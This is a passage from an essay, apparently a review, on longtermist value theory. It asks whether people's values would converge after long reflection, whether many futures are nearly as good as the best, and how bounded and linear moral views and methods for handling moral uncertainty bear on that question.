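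People may also not want open-ended advice. Forethought expects some to ask only for reflection that takes as given a religion, an environmental ideal or the priority of biological humans. Politicians already choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Two rival movements with superintelligent advisers could each become much better at pursuing their existing aims.

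Even a person who knew what they would value after reflection might decline to act on it. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special weight, and would spend the money differently. Many people would buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on the good as such, would expect it not to change their views, or would see their idealised self as undesirably alien.

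A defender of convergence could reply that a good adviser would explain the reasons one step at a time, so no one would have to defer to a stranger's conclusions. Cotton-Barratt's observations about ordinary moral progress support this reply. Forethought answers that an argument that would persuade someone after millions of years and with far greater intelligence may not persuade them now. It compares persuading them now to explaining to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE why online privacy matters.

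In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people cannot forever aim to approximate the person they would become under ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often in the here and now. If he is right, even someone eager to reflect would have to make some choices that reflection had not already settled.

### The immortal dictator

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes an immortal dictator whose case can test these arguments together. The dictator holds all power, has unlimited time, and could consult the best possible advisers. Nobody can pressure them to conform, and no rival can force them to compromise or adapt. If reflection reliably leads people to what is good, it should lead the dictator there too, and none of the usual social pressures could explain the result.

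According to the paper, it is very implausible that the dictator would inevitably discover what is valuable and pursue it. They might learn what is good and not care. If moral beliefs always motivate people strongly, the dictator could avoid learning the truth to protect their existing aims, or commit their resources to those aims in advance so that a later change of heart would make no difference. Any of this could happen even if moral realism is true.

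*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is more hopeful. It argues that a person with an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) and no rivals would be safer than anyone in history, and that this safety would make them act better and gradually become a better person. It concludes that the result would probably be good or even near-optimal, though the transition might be bad and there would be a 1–10% risk of a very bad outcome.

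This argument assumes that cruelty comes largely from fear and competition. *Alignment to evil* objects that a dictator might remove their own tendency to change their values in response to abstract arguments. They could also grow more callous. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* notes that people willing to seize control are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). On a fussy view, even a kind dictator might achieve very little of the achievable value.

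The dictator test is strong evidence against the claim that convergence is inevitable, but weaker evidence against the claim that it is likely. Suppose that any person with enough time and good advice has a 10% chance of adopting the evaluating view and acting on it, and all other uses of resources are worthless. On a linear view, giving everything to one randomly chosen person yields an expected *F* of 0.1. Dividing the resources equally among a million people yields the same expected *F*, and if they reflect independently, the risk of getting nothing is much lower.

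Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that powerholders might reflect better if they meet equals who disagree with them, whereas a lone dictator might hear only from yes-men who depend on the dictator for everything. It argues that most of this benefit would probably come from increasing the number of powerholders from 1 to somewhere between 10 and 100.

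## The case that values stay different after reflection

Forethought argues that most people with power would probably fail to find out what is good or fail to care about it, even after long reflection. Full convergence requires people both to agree on values and to be motivated to act on them. In Forethought's view, if moral realism is true, people might come to agree on the facts about value but may not want to act on them. If antirealism is true, people will probably want to act on the values they reach, but they have little reason to reach the same ones.

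### If there are moral facts

If moral truth does not depend on what people want, it could be very different from what they want. Forethought expects that the correct view would strike most people as weird or even alien. People can accept strange truths, as physicists did with quantum mechanics, but accepting a strange moral truth might also require them to give up most of what they own.

Whether people would act on a strange moral truth depends on how moral beliefs relate to motivation. Externalists hold that the two have no necessary connection, so someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If externalism is true, even a society that had settled every question in ethics might not change its behavior.

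Internalists hold that anyone who believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat more averse to stealing than they would otherwise be. If they are right, moral agreement is more likely to change behaviour, but people also have the same reason as the dictator to avoid learning the truth. Forethought suggests this may be why people dislike lectures about their duty to donate.

Avoiding a moral belief is harder than holding it and ignoring it. People would need to suspect what the truth is in order to avoid it, and they would have to keep avoiding it while their children, rivals and advisers were free to learn it. But internalism, the view that moral beliefs motivate the people who hold them, may require only weak motivation. The wish to own a galaxy could easily outweigh a slight aversion to wasting one. Forethought still thinks full convergence is more likely under realism than under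 antirealism.

It is less clear that the moral truth would be alien. In *Moral Anti-Realism*, Gloor (2022) describes a form of realism on which the true morality is whatever people who want to do the most good would agree on under ideal conditions. If such a morality exists, at least those people could come to embrace it. Gloor thinks the strongest version of this claim is almost certainly false.

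Realists and antirealists can also make the same predictions. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* gives the example of an antirealist follower of Kant and a realist who both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection. They disagree only about whether those ideals are true. Similarly, an antirealist follower of Hume and a different kind of realist could both expect humans never to agree. Settling the dispute about realism would therefore not settle whether people will converge, which depends on whether anything draws different people toward the same values.

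### If there are no moral facts

Subjectivists who judge the future by what they would value after reflection could still expect convergence if there were one correct way to reflect and it led everyone to the same values. Forethought replies that this fits badly with the usual reasons for being a subjectivist, since someone who doubts that there are objective facts about what is good should also doubt that there are any about how to reflect. And if a person doesn't endorse the supposedly correct method, it is unclear why they should follow it over the one they prefer.

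People who each reflect in their own way can reach the same view only by giving the same answers to a long list of questions. Forethought calls these questions "free parameters", a term for quantities that a theory leaves open.

Suppose two people start with different views and both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise total pleasure minus suffering. They now agree about more than most moral philosophers do, but they may still disagree about what pleasure is. One might think it is a feeling that all pleasant experiences share, and the other that it is any experience its subject wants to continue. They could then disagree about whether a digital mind feels pleasure if it wants its experiences to continue but has no feeling that humans would recognise as pleasant.

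They also have to agree on which brains or other physical structures produce the most pleasure from a given amount of matter and energy. This is partly a factual question, and experiments or superintelligent advisers might settle it once both people define pleasure the same way.

Finally, they have to agree on which experiences are best. Even if both believe that the right computation is enough to produce a mind, they would still have to choose from the vast range of experiences that computers could support, including kinds that nobody has had and that would be hard to discover. If antirealism is true, these experiences have no shared, obvious quality that shows how valuable they are. Forethought compares relying on common human preferences for agreement with expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

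People who are not classical utilitarians have even more to settle. They need a theory of welfare, a view on whether anything besides welfare matters, and a way to trade one good against another. If each extra amount of a good adds less value than the last, they also need the exact function that describes the decline.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the chances of disagreement on separate questions compound. Suppose that complete agreement requires the same answers to 20 questions, and that two people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each one. If the questions are independent, the chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If the chance of agreeing on each question is 99%, the chance of complete agreement rises to about 82%. But the questions may not be independent. A person's trust in simple theories could influence many of their answers, and two people who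 shared that trust would then agree much more often than the calculation suggests.

### Choosing how to reflect

People also have to choose a method of reflection. When their preferences conflict, they have to decide which to give up, or whether consistency matters enough to give up any. They have to weigh intuitions about particular cases against the appeal of a simple theory, and decide which arguments to accept and how far they are willing to move from their present values.

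In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith finds problems with each method he considers for settling these choices. One is to ask what a person would value if they had all the relevant information, but someone who could hold that much information would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny, intricate machines. This being insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but it can't explain why its ideal world is good, except to say that what happens there is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious.

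Unlike a realist, a subjectivist has no independent truth to check the galaxy-sized adviser's advice against, so they have to decide whether this being is still the right person to ask.

The same problem arises with much smaller changes. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods or errors in logic turns many altruists who read it into egoists. The same person might call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and a revelation afterward. The facts about the novel don't settle whether ideal reflection includes reading it, so someone has to decide. The order of people's experiences could also affect the values they end up with, even if everyone eventually has all the same experiences.

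Another option is to let each person choose the method according to their present preferences. But people can be as conflicted about methods as they are about everything else. If their present choice were final, they also couldn't reject a method later if it led them to abandon something they cherish. Appealing to the method they would choose after ideal reflection is circular. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who disagree about voting procedures to vote on the matter using the best procedure.

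The problems Carlsmith finds support Hubin's suggestion that there may be no single answer to what a person would want after reflection. If there isn't, it would be strange to expect two people to agree reliably. You might also judge the same future to be close to the best possible or nearly worthless, depending on how you reflected.

Carlsmith does expect some agreement among a person's possible idealised selves. He thinks few of his own would want to fill the world with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. He might reasonably prefer a world designed by any of them to one he designed without further reflection. Agreement of this kind could rule out many terrible futures, but it would not settle which of the good ones to pursue.

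Gloor illustrates the practical choices with a thought experiment in which you have unlimited time to think in a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and simulations of how you would have turned out in other circumstances. You might become lonely if you reflected alone, but if you invited friends, you might drift toward their views. The adviser could influence you through its wording even if it tried to be neutral. You would also be far from poverty, illness and other emergencies, so you might lose the sense of urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to helping others.

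Some people would enter the mansion with convictions they meant to protect, while others would try to keep every question open. Gloor thinks that neither approach is best for everyone. One argument for staying open is that you can only gain from it. If reflection leads everyone to the same values, you will find them, and if it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other. Gloor replies that people who already have firm convictions can lose something they care about by staying open. If so, a committed environmentalist or religious believer might refuse open-ended reflection without being mistaken, and their values would probably stay different from other people's.

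### Ten metres and a hundred miles

Forethought argues that people could agree about many things today and still end up with very different values, because they have barely begun to reflect. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together. If they keep going for a hundred miles, even a slight difference in direction will take them far apart. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles.

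Some of today's agreement is also about means, like the paperclip and staple societies' shared rule against stealing. Hedonists and people who think welfare consists of getting what you want both favor curing diseases. But once people are healthy and rich, they can pursue their ultimate aims more directly, and their ideal lives may become very different. A life designed for pleasure alone might be uniform bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy. To someone who values satisfied desires, this could be worse than an ordinary life.

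MacAskill gives the walking analogy a mathematical form in *Better Futures*. Each person's moral view is a point on a plane, and reflection moves it at random, like a speck of dust jittering in water. If everyone starts at the same point and moves independently, the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of the time spent reflecting, so reflecting for a hundred times as long makes it ten times as large. This distance is always √2 times the expected distance of either view from the start. It grows more slowly than it would if people walked in straight lines, but it keeps growing.

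This model illustrates divergence but is not evidence for it, because it leaves out anything that might draw views together. If views move along a line in random steps with a typical size of 1, the typical gap between two people after 10,000 steps is about 141. But if each person also moves 1% of the way back toward a common point at every step, the typical gap levels off at about 10.

The common point could be a moral truth, or something that human psychology makes attractive. Cotton-Barratt observes that thoughtful people often find the same arguments persuasive, which is some evidence that people are drawn to a common point. Gloor says that his past changes of mind do not seem to have been random. He was trying to follow logical arguments and deeply held intuitions, and he expects to keep doing so. His account suggests that a person's reflection can have a direction, though the direction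 may differ between people. Even a gap of 10 would be too large if two people had to be within 1 of each other to want the same future.

Technology for altering minds could widen the gap between people's values. Forethought expects that some people might remain basically human, while others might enhance their biology or upload their minds to computers and then change themselves into many different forms. People might also rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. In the model, these differences would make the random steps larger. If shared human nature had kept people's values close, the differences would also weaken that pull. But if a moral truth was drawing their values together, better minds might find it sooner.

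### When one missing value ruins the future

*Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known argument that small changes in values can be disastrous. Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited from human values reliably and in detail. He would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings who pursue pleasures he can't imagine, but he thinks such a galaxy would come about only if whoever shaped the future wanted something like it.

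Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without the human dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. Another might want to feel love and discovery without caring whether either was real, and fill the future with illusions. A third might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, leaving nobody to enjoy what it learned. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin the future, not that losing any value at all would.

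Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. A mind that never tried anything new would miss better options, but an efficient agent needs to explore only until further searching is no longer worth the effort, and can then repeat the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

Other minds might still share some human values. One commenter on the essay gives evolved aliens a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of sharing the human kind of boredom, and a low chance of having a sense of humour. For an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the commenter rates the chance as medium for pleasure and pain, and low for boredom and humour.

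Yudkowsky mostly treats human values as a single set and contrasts them with those of a badly designed AI. Another reader objected that there is "a lot of room for variance within that human dot", so a future based on human values could still horrify a particular human. Yudkowsky's own example of a future full of illusions supports this objection. Hedonists think an illusion of love is as good as real love if it feels the same, so many of them would not consider that future a disaster. If it is nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards, he has as much to fear from a world run by hedonists as from some badly designed AI systems.

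Adding something to a set of values may do less damage than leaving something out. *On the fragility of values* considers an agent that maximises the sum of complete human values and some other aim. If the most the other aim can contribute is small compared with human values, the agent will still create a good world, because it would never give up a large amount of human value for a small gain elsewhere. The essay concludes that values are fragile while someone is trying to define them, but fairly robust once they are fully specified. If two people's values differed only by one small extra concern, each might therefore lose little if the other were in charge.

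### How much divergence should we expect?

The argument from free parameters supports pessimism about the future only if different answers would make the future much worse. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions when something optimises for them to an extreme degree. If this claim is false, or if many different futures are nearly as good as the best, people could disagree on several of the 20 questions and still create a future that each of them considered mostly great.

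The size of the loss depends on what people disagree about. Suppose one person gives 60% of the weight to knowledge and 40% to pleasure, and another does the reverse. If the value of each good grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, each person would spend everything on their favorite. By the other's standards, a future run by one of them would be two-thirds as good as the best possible future. If value grows with the square root of resources, each would divide their spending between the two goods, and the figure rises to about 92%.

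In this example, both futures count as mostly great, so differences in emphasis are not enough to support Forethought's conclusion. Nearly all the value is lost only if each person considers what the other produces almost worthless. This could happen if they disagreed about which experiences are best and one of them filled galaxies with a kind of experience in which the other saw no value. The case for pessimism therefore depends much more on disagreements like this one than on the number of free parameters.

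Many people may not care about galaxies. In Tremlett's symposium, Gloor pointed out that many people's life goals do not require huge resources, so a peaceful and prosperous future within the solar system would satisfy much of what people alive today want for themselves and those they love.

Gloor is sure that moral views will converge to some degree, but he thinks people often overstate how much. He compares moral views to mountains hidden in fog. If moral realism is true, the fog will clear to show a single mountain. He expects several, because ideas like "doing good impartially" can be made precise in more than one defensible way. For example, people who share this aim might still disagree about whether it is good to create additional happy people. Someone can choose one view while knowing that others have good reasons to choose another.

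*F* depends greatly on the number of mountains. Suppose that everyone has equal resources, that all views are equally popular, and that each view considers the others' projects worthless. Then *F* is 0.2 by each view's standards if people end up with five views, and one in a million if they end up with a million. The free parameters are a good reason to expect more than one view, but a much weaker guide to whether there will be five or a million. Shared arguments could lead people to a few widely held views even if nothing led everyone to the same one.

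Forethought's objection to the humans-only case is that shared human preferences are too vague a guide, but this also depends on the target being narrow. If the target is wider, human nature might be enough to guide people to it. Besides giving people similar preferences, human nature could affect which arguments they find convincing and how far they are willing to move from their intuitions, which would settle some of the choices about how to reflect. Nobody knows whether human minds are similar enough for this to bring people to the same detailed view.

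Human values could also overlap a lot with each other, somewhat less with those of evolved aliens, and very little with those of AI systems, as the ratings of boredom and humour suggest. On an easygoing view, a future shaped by humans could then be much better than one shaped by AI systems, even if humans never fully agreed. On a fussy view, the extra overlap might be worth little, because one wrong answer could lose most of the value.

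People who never fully agree could still end up closer to those who started out like them. One reply to Cotton-Barratt is that it would be strange if people's values after reflection had nothing to do with their present views, culture or background. Forethought also mentions versions of the humans-only case for people who share a nation, religion or moral outlook. But its objection to the original case applies to these versions too. Two members of the same church may have much more in common than two strangers, but they probably can't work out from their faith which of countless possible experiences to create in a distant galaxy.

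## The case that many different futures are nearly as good as the best

Lasting disagreement about what to do with distant galaxies matters only if a great future requires using them well. On an easygoing view, it doesn't, because many different futures are nearly as good as the best. People could then keep their differences and live more or less as they like, and the future would lose little value.

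Forethought offers a rough test for telling easygoing views from fussy ones. It covers only futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to promote whatever is best. A view is fussy if, by its standards, mostly-great futures are very unlikely under those conditions, say less than 1%. The more likely they are, the more easygoing the view is. The test excludes extra effort because it is meant to show whether people could end up in a great future without aiming for one.

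### Common-sense utopia

The case for the easygoing view, that many different futures are nearly as good as the best, rests largely on the appeal of a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion happy and free people live in one solar system. They choose among many groups and cultures and bargain instead of fighting wars. Science advances without endangering anyone, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

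By ordinary standards, this future has at least a large fraction of the best possible future's value. On a linear view it has only a tiny fraction, because humanity could eventually reach about 10^22 stars, and a civilisation that used all of them equally well would be about 10^22 times as good.

Anyone who accepts that figure also has to accept extraordinary gambles. In Tremlett's 2025 symposium, MacAskill considered a gamble with a one-in-10^22 chance of an ideal society across all the stars, and extinction otherwise. If a utopia confined to the solar system has less than 10^-22 of all possible value, the gamble is better than a guarantee of that utopia. MacAskill said that this "seems wild" and that it troubles him more than any other problem for classical utilitarianism.

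Tyler John asked whether the real problem was fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome can be better than a guaranteed decent one. MacAskill replied that the problem also arises with ordinary probabilities. Suppose we can choose either a guaranteed utopia or a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. On a linear view, the gamble is twice as good, but MacAskill still finds choosing it problematic.

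A bounded view can avoid these conclusions. If common-sense utopia has half the maximum possible value, no gamble with less than a 50% chance of success can be better, however good the outcome would be if it succeeded.

Explaining where the limit comes from is harder. John thought it would be strange to find "written in the stars" that 10^12 people are wonderful and any more add nothing. David Manheim, another participant, suggested that variety might explain the limit. If near-copies of existing lives add little, a limited number of people could exhaust most of the available value. Gloor, who thinks the smaller utopia would give existing people much of what they want, didn't want other considerations to swamp this completely. MacAskill said that views on which extra value diminishes also have serious problems, and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

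### Flaws that people might not notice

Forethought concludes that the intuitive judgment about common-sense utopia is probably mistaken, partly because societies have often contained terrible wrongs that few people recognised. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social rank, and even the victims often didn't see these as wrong.

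Many moral views also imply that today's world is a catastrophe. Environmentalists point to the destruction of species and ecosystems, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms. Though these views differ widely, each implies that a single flaw deprives the world of much of its potential value.

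Common-sense utopia could have flaws of this kind too. Its people might own digital minds that don't suffer but are far worse off than they could have been. If people instead let these minds vote, the minds might soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance. A broadly liberal society could ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. People could also design their children to be content with mediocre lives, so nobody would complain about them.

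Someone with an easygoing view can reply that each of these flaws is ruinous only on a view that is already fussy about it. The examples show that a view can be fussy in many ways, but not that fussy views are more likely to be correct.

### Multiplying the factors

A simple model from Forethought illustrates how one flaw could remove most of the future's value. It scores the future on several independent factors, such as the treatment of digital minds, the size of the population and the variety of lives. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. Since each score averages 0.5, the mean value with *N* factors is 2^-*N*. With five factors, the mean is 1/32, or about 0.03, and only a quarter of futures have a value above 0.034. A future with four perfect scores and one score of 0.05 has a value of 0.05, although its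 average score is 0.81.

These products must be rescaled so that a best feasible future has a value of 1. With five factors, a future at the 99.99th percentile has a product of about 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs a product above half that, or 0.32. About 0.6% of futures reach it, which makes the view fussy by Forethought's 1% test. This result depends almost entirely on multiplying the five scores. If value were their average instead, about 62% of futures would be mostly great.

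Forethought gives two examples to support multiplying the factors that determine a future's value. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many factors multiplied together. And someone whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to a typical person than to the people with the best lives. But depression makes the rest of a person's life worse by affecting how they experience it, whereas mistreating digital minds in one galaxy need not make anyone in another galaxy less happy. Adding the values of the two galaxies may therefore be more reasonable than multiplying them.

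Some factors multiply even on simple views. A total utilitarian, for example, values a population at its size times its average welfare, so a vast population with almost no welfare is worth little.

The model also raises a problem for anyone who wants to improve the future. In comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a 2025 forum summary of Forethought's argument, Carl Shulman pointed out that if value is the product of very many factors, people who fix one will still get many others wrong. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with 100 factors but thought it might not be with five. He added that people might be able to improve all the factors together.

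Moorhouse noted that making the factors more correlated raises the expected value even if no factor improves on average. For example, if all five scores were always equal, the mean product would be 1/6, more than five times the mean for independent scores.

### Linear views

In a more systematic argument, Forethought classifies moral views by how the maximum achievable value depends on resources, then examines what a future must have to count as mostly great under each kind of view.

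| Kind of view | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|
| Linear | Nearly all reachable resources, in close to the best use |
| Bounded, applied to the whole universe | In practice, the same as a linear view |
| Bounded, applied to humanity's contribution, with goods and bads counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Bounded, applied to humanity's contribution, with bads subtracted from goods | A large enough surplus of good over bad |

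Forethought sets aside views on which achievable value grows faster than resources, because it considers them very implausible. It also sets aside views on which value grows without limit but more slowly than resources, which it finds fussier and less plausible than bounded views.

On linear views, a future must be enormous in scale to be nearly as good as the best. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, unless other galaxies were also put to extremely good use.

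People would also have to use those galaxies in the right way. On a linear view, each large region adds to the total independently of the others. Some arrangement of matter must therefore produce the most value for the resources it uses, and the ideal future repeats it as often as possible. It might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a brief experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If few other arrangements are even half as good, a universe full of free and happy people could still fall far short of the best.

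### How much better are the best uses of resources?

The argument against easygoing linear views therefore depends on how much better the best uses are than the ones people would probably choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests the demanding claim that this gap is thousandfold, which it calls "extremity of the best".

Some of the evidence comes from how people describe their best moments. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought him were worth ten years of life. Forethought suspects both were exaggerating, but thinks their words still reveal something about how intense the experiences were.

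In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that human pleasure and pain span at least a hundredfold range, far more than a scale from 0 to 10 usually allows. Their pilot survey, in which 97 respondents compared their two most intense experiences, tested two of the hypothesis's five predictions, and they describe the support as tentative. A thousandfold difference would require about ten successive twofold gaps like those in the survey.

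There is evidence that pleasure rises only with the logarithm of its cause, a pattern known as a Weber–Fechner law. This suggests that the best experiences may not be much better than good ones. However, *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that such a law could hold within each kind of experience while some kinds remain far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet holding a baby may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

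People's choices also suggest a smaller difference, even when they don't involve gambles. In one such choice, you can have either ten years as good as your best moments, or three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the ten good years suggests that the best possible experience is at most about 1,200 times as good as your best moments.

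In informal polls by MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi, people generally refused a coin toss between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experience, perhaps only because they were afraid to die.

Human experience may also be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. Evolution may explain why terrible pain is much easier to produce in humans than rapture. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but it can't gain nearly as much that quickly. Minds with a different history might be capable of joys as intense as the worst human pain.

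The comparison is even harder under other theories of value. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object would be a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

Forethought's 2025 essay reaches a different conclusion from the 2026 paper. It argues that value per unit of resources probably has a fat tail, meaning that extremely good uses are more common than they would be under a bell curve. It notes that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern. It adds that even someone unsure whether the tail is fat should average the possible distributions, and that this average will itself have a fat tail.

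*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism about how much better the best futures are than others. A fat tail in the distribution of value does not by itself show that the best futures are a thousand times better, because small changes in the tail's thickness can greatly change how common extreme values are. Physics also limits how much value a given amount of matter could produce, so the tail has to end somewhere.

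The two conclusions are compatible, because a linear view can be fussy even if the best uses of resources are not a thousand times better than ordinary ones. If ordinary uses are a tenth as good as the best, a future made up entirely of them has a value of 0.1. That is well below the mostly-great threshold, but 100 times better than if ordinary uses were a thousandth as good. Someone who is agnostic about extremity of the best can therefore still think that mostly-great futures are rare, while being much less sure that the others are nearly worthless.

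### Views with a limit on value

A bounded view is easygoing only if its limit on value falls within a fairly narrow range. The limit must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that the present world isn't already close. If the present world were already close, the potential value of the future would no longer be a strong reason to prevent extinction.

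The most natural bounded view applies the limit to the universe as a whole. The universe may be far larger than the part we can observe, and if it is, Forethought thinks it very probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity would then make only a tiny difference to the total, and almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over such a small range.

Suppose, for example, that *n* units of good have a value of *n*/(*n* + 1), which never exceeds 1, and that humanity can produce 99 units. If nothing else exists, humanity can achieve about half of its possible value with 1% of its resources. But if aliens have already produced a million units, the view becomes linear in practice, so using 1% of the resources adds only about 1% of the value that humanity could have added.

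Related results hold for many other views on which the value of a world is not the sum of its parts. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) argues that such views often imply the same choices as an additive view if the population that nobody's choices can affect is large enough. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, then implies the same choices as a view that adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a fixed level. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the unaffected population may be large enough for this to matter. Their argument would be weaker if humanity turned out to be nearly alone.

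If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, aliens don't affect the calculation. One problem with this view is that it can favor an option even when another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value for the universe as a whole, and a better chance of reaching some of them.

A view that limits how much value a future can have also needs a way to combine goods and bads. One method applies the limit to each separately and then subtracts the bads from the goods. If n units of either count as n/(n + 1), a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad scores 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, while a future with 5 units of good and nothing bad scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The other method subtracts the bads before applying the limit. The first future then has 9 units left and scores 0.9, which is higher than the second future's unchanged 0.83.

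A view that counts goods and bads separately is extremely fussy. Suppose that common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the limit on good, and that bads count as heavily as goods. If a civilisation spans all 10^22 stars and one part in 10^22 of what it produces is bad, it produces one star system's worth of bad, which is enough to get at least halfway to the limit on bad. Even if everything else is wonderful, the total value is below 0.5, where 1 is the limit on good.

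The result is worse if there is no limit to how bad a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and suggests that a hell ten times as large would plausibly be ten times as bad. Even smaller amounts of bad could then outweigh any amount of good, and some views of this kind imply that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

The fussiness of separate counting also depends on the unit in which good and bad things are counted. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader called OscarD objected that the unit could be a moment, a whole life or a galaxy, and that it is hard to say which. If it is a moment, every headache adds to the total of bad, but if it is a whole life, a happy person's headaches add nothing, and the total is zero in a civilisation where everyone has a good life.

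Subtracting bads from goods makes a view easygoing, because a large civilisation can contain a great deal of bad and still have enough good left over. Forethought objects that a tiny change can then make a large difference to the future's value. If a million galaxies of suffering were exactly offset by galaxies of flourishing, the total value would be zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great, although almost nothing about it would have changed.

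OscarD proposed avoiding this problem by multiplying people's average welfare by a function of the population that rises more and more slowly as the population grows. In the example, average welfare is close to zero, and one more happy star system hardly changes it. MacAskill agreed that this view avoids the tipping problem and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar one. But he pointed out that it still has to exclude everyone outside humanity's influence to avoid becoming linear in practice, and that it probably implies that near-term extinction would be good in expectation. OscarD accepted these as important weaknesses and said they were partly why he favored adding up welfare.

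Forethought concludes that easygoing views are only a small and rather implausible share of the possible views. Their small share is a weak reason to reject them, since one plausible view could deserve more confidence than many implausible ones. The specific objections are stronger, but linear views also have consequences that MacAskill finds wild. Someone could reasonably find a tipping problem easier to accept than a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction.

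### Weighing the views against one another

A person who can't decide between these views can give each some credence and average them. Forethought works through an example with three views, each given a credence of one third. Both bounded views subtract bads from goods.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
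| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia has an average value of about 0.53, so it counts as mostly great. But this average is calculated as if the difference between extinction and a best feasible future were equally important on all three views.

Forethought rejects that assumption because it makes the importance of a view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to cut the unbounded view to less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices between outcomes of a fixed size. MacAskill calls the method a big mistake in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, and says it seems natural only because of the notation.

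An alternative is to look for outcomes that seem equally good or equally bad on two views. Suffering adds up without limit on both the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. The best future is plausibly equally good on the two bounded views. Making the table fit these judgments requires multiplying every number in the unbounded column by 10,000. A best feasible future is then worth about 3,334 on average and common-sense utopia about 0.87, so the utopia's share of best feasible value falls from 0.53 to about 0.0003, even though the person's confidence in each view hasn't changed.

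The method can also reverse a decision. Forethought compares a cautious option with a risky one:

- The cautious option gives a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The risky option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

If the near-best future is as valuable as a best feasible one and the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the cautious option averages 0.53 with the numbers in the table, and the risky one averages about −333, far worse than extinction. Multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000 raises the cautious option's average to about 167 and the risky one's to about 1,667.

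Forethought also considers variance normalisation, which makes a typical difference between outcomes equally important on every view. Under this method, the cautious option scores slightly higher than the other.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the most plausible methods for handling moral uncertainty give unbounded views more influence over choices between good futures, so people who are unsure should act as if they held a fussy view. But methods that give more weight to views with more at stake can let ever more extreme views dominate the decision, as in the stubbed-toe example. Someone could be two-thirds confident in easygoing views and still not know whether to treat common-sense utopia as nearly the best future or as nearly worthless.

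### Should people aim for a narrow target?

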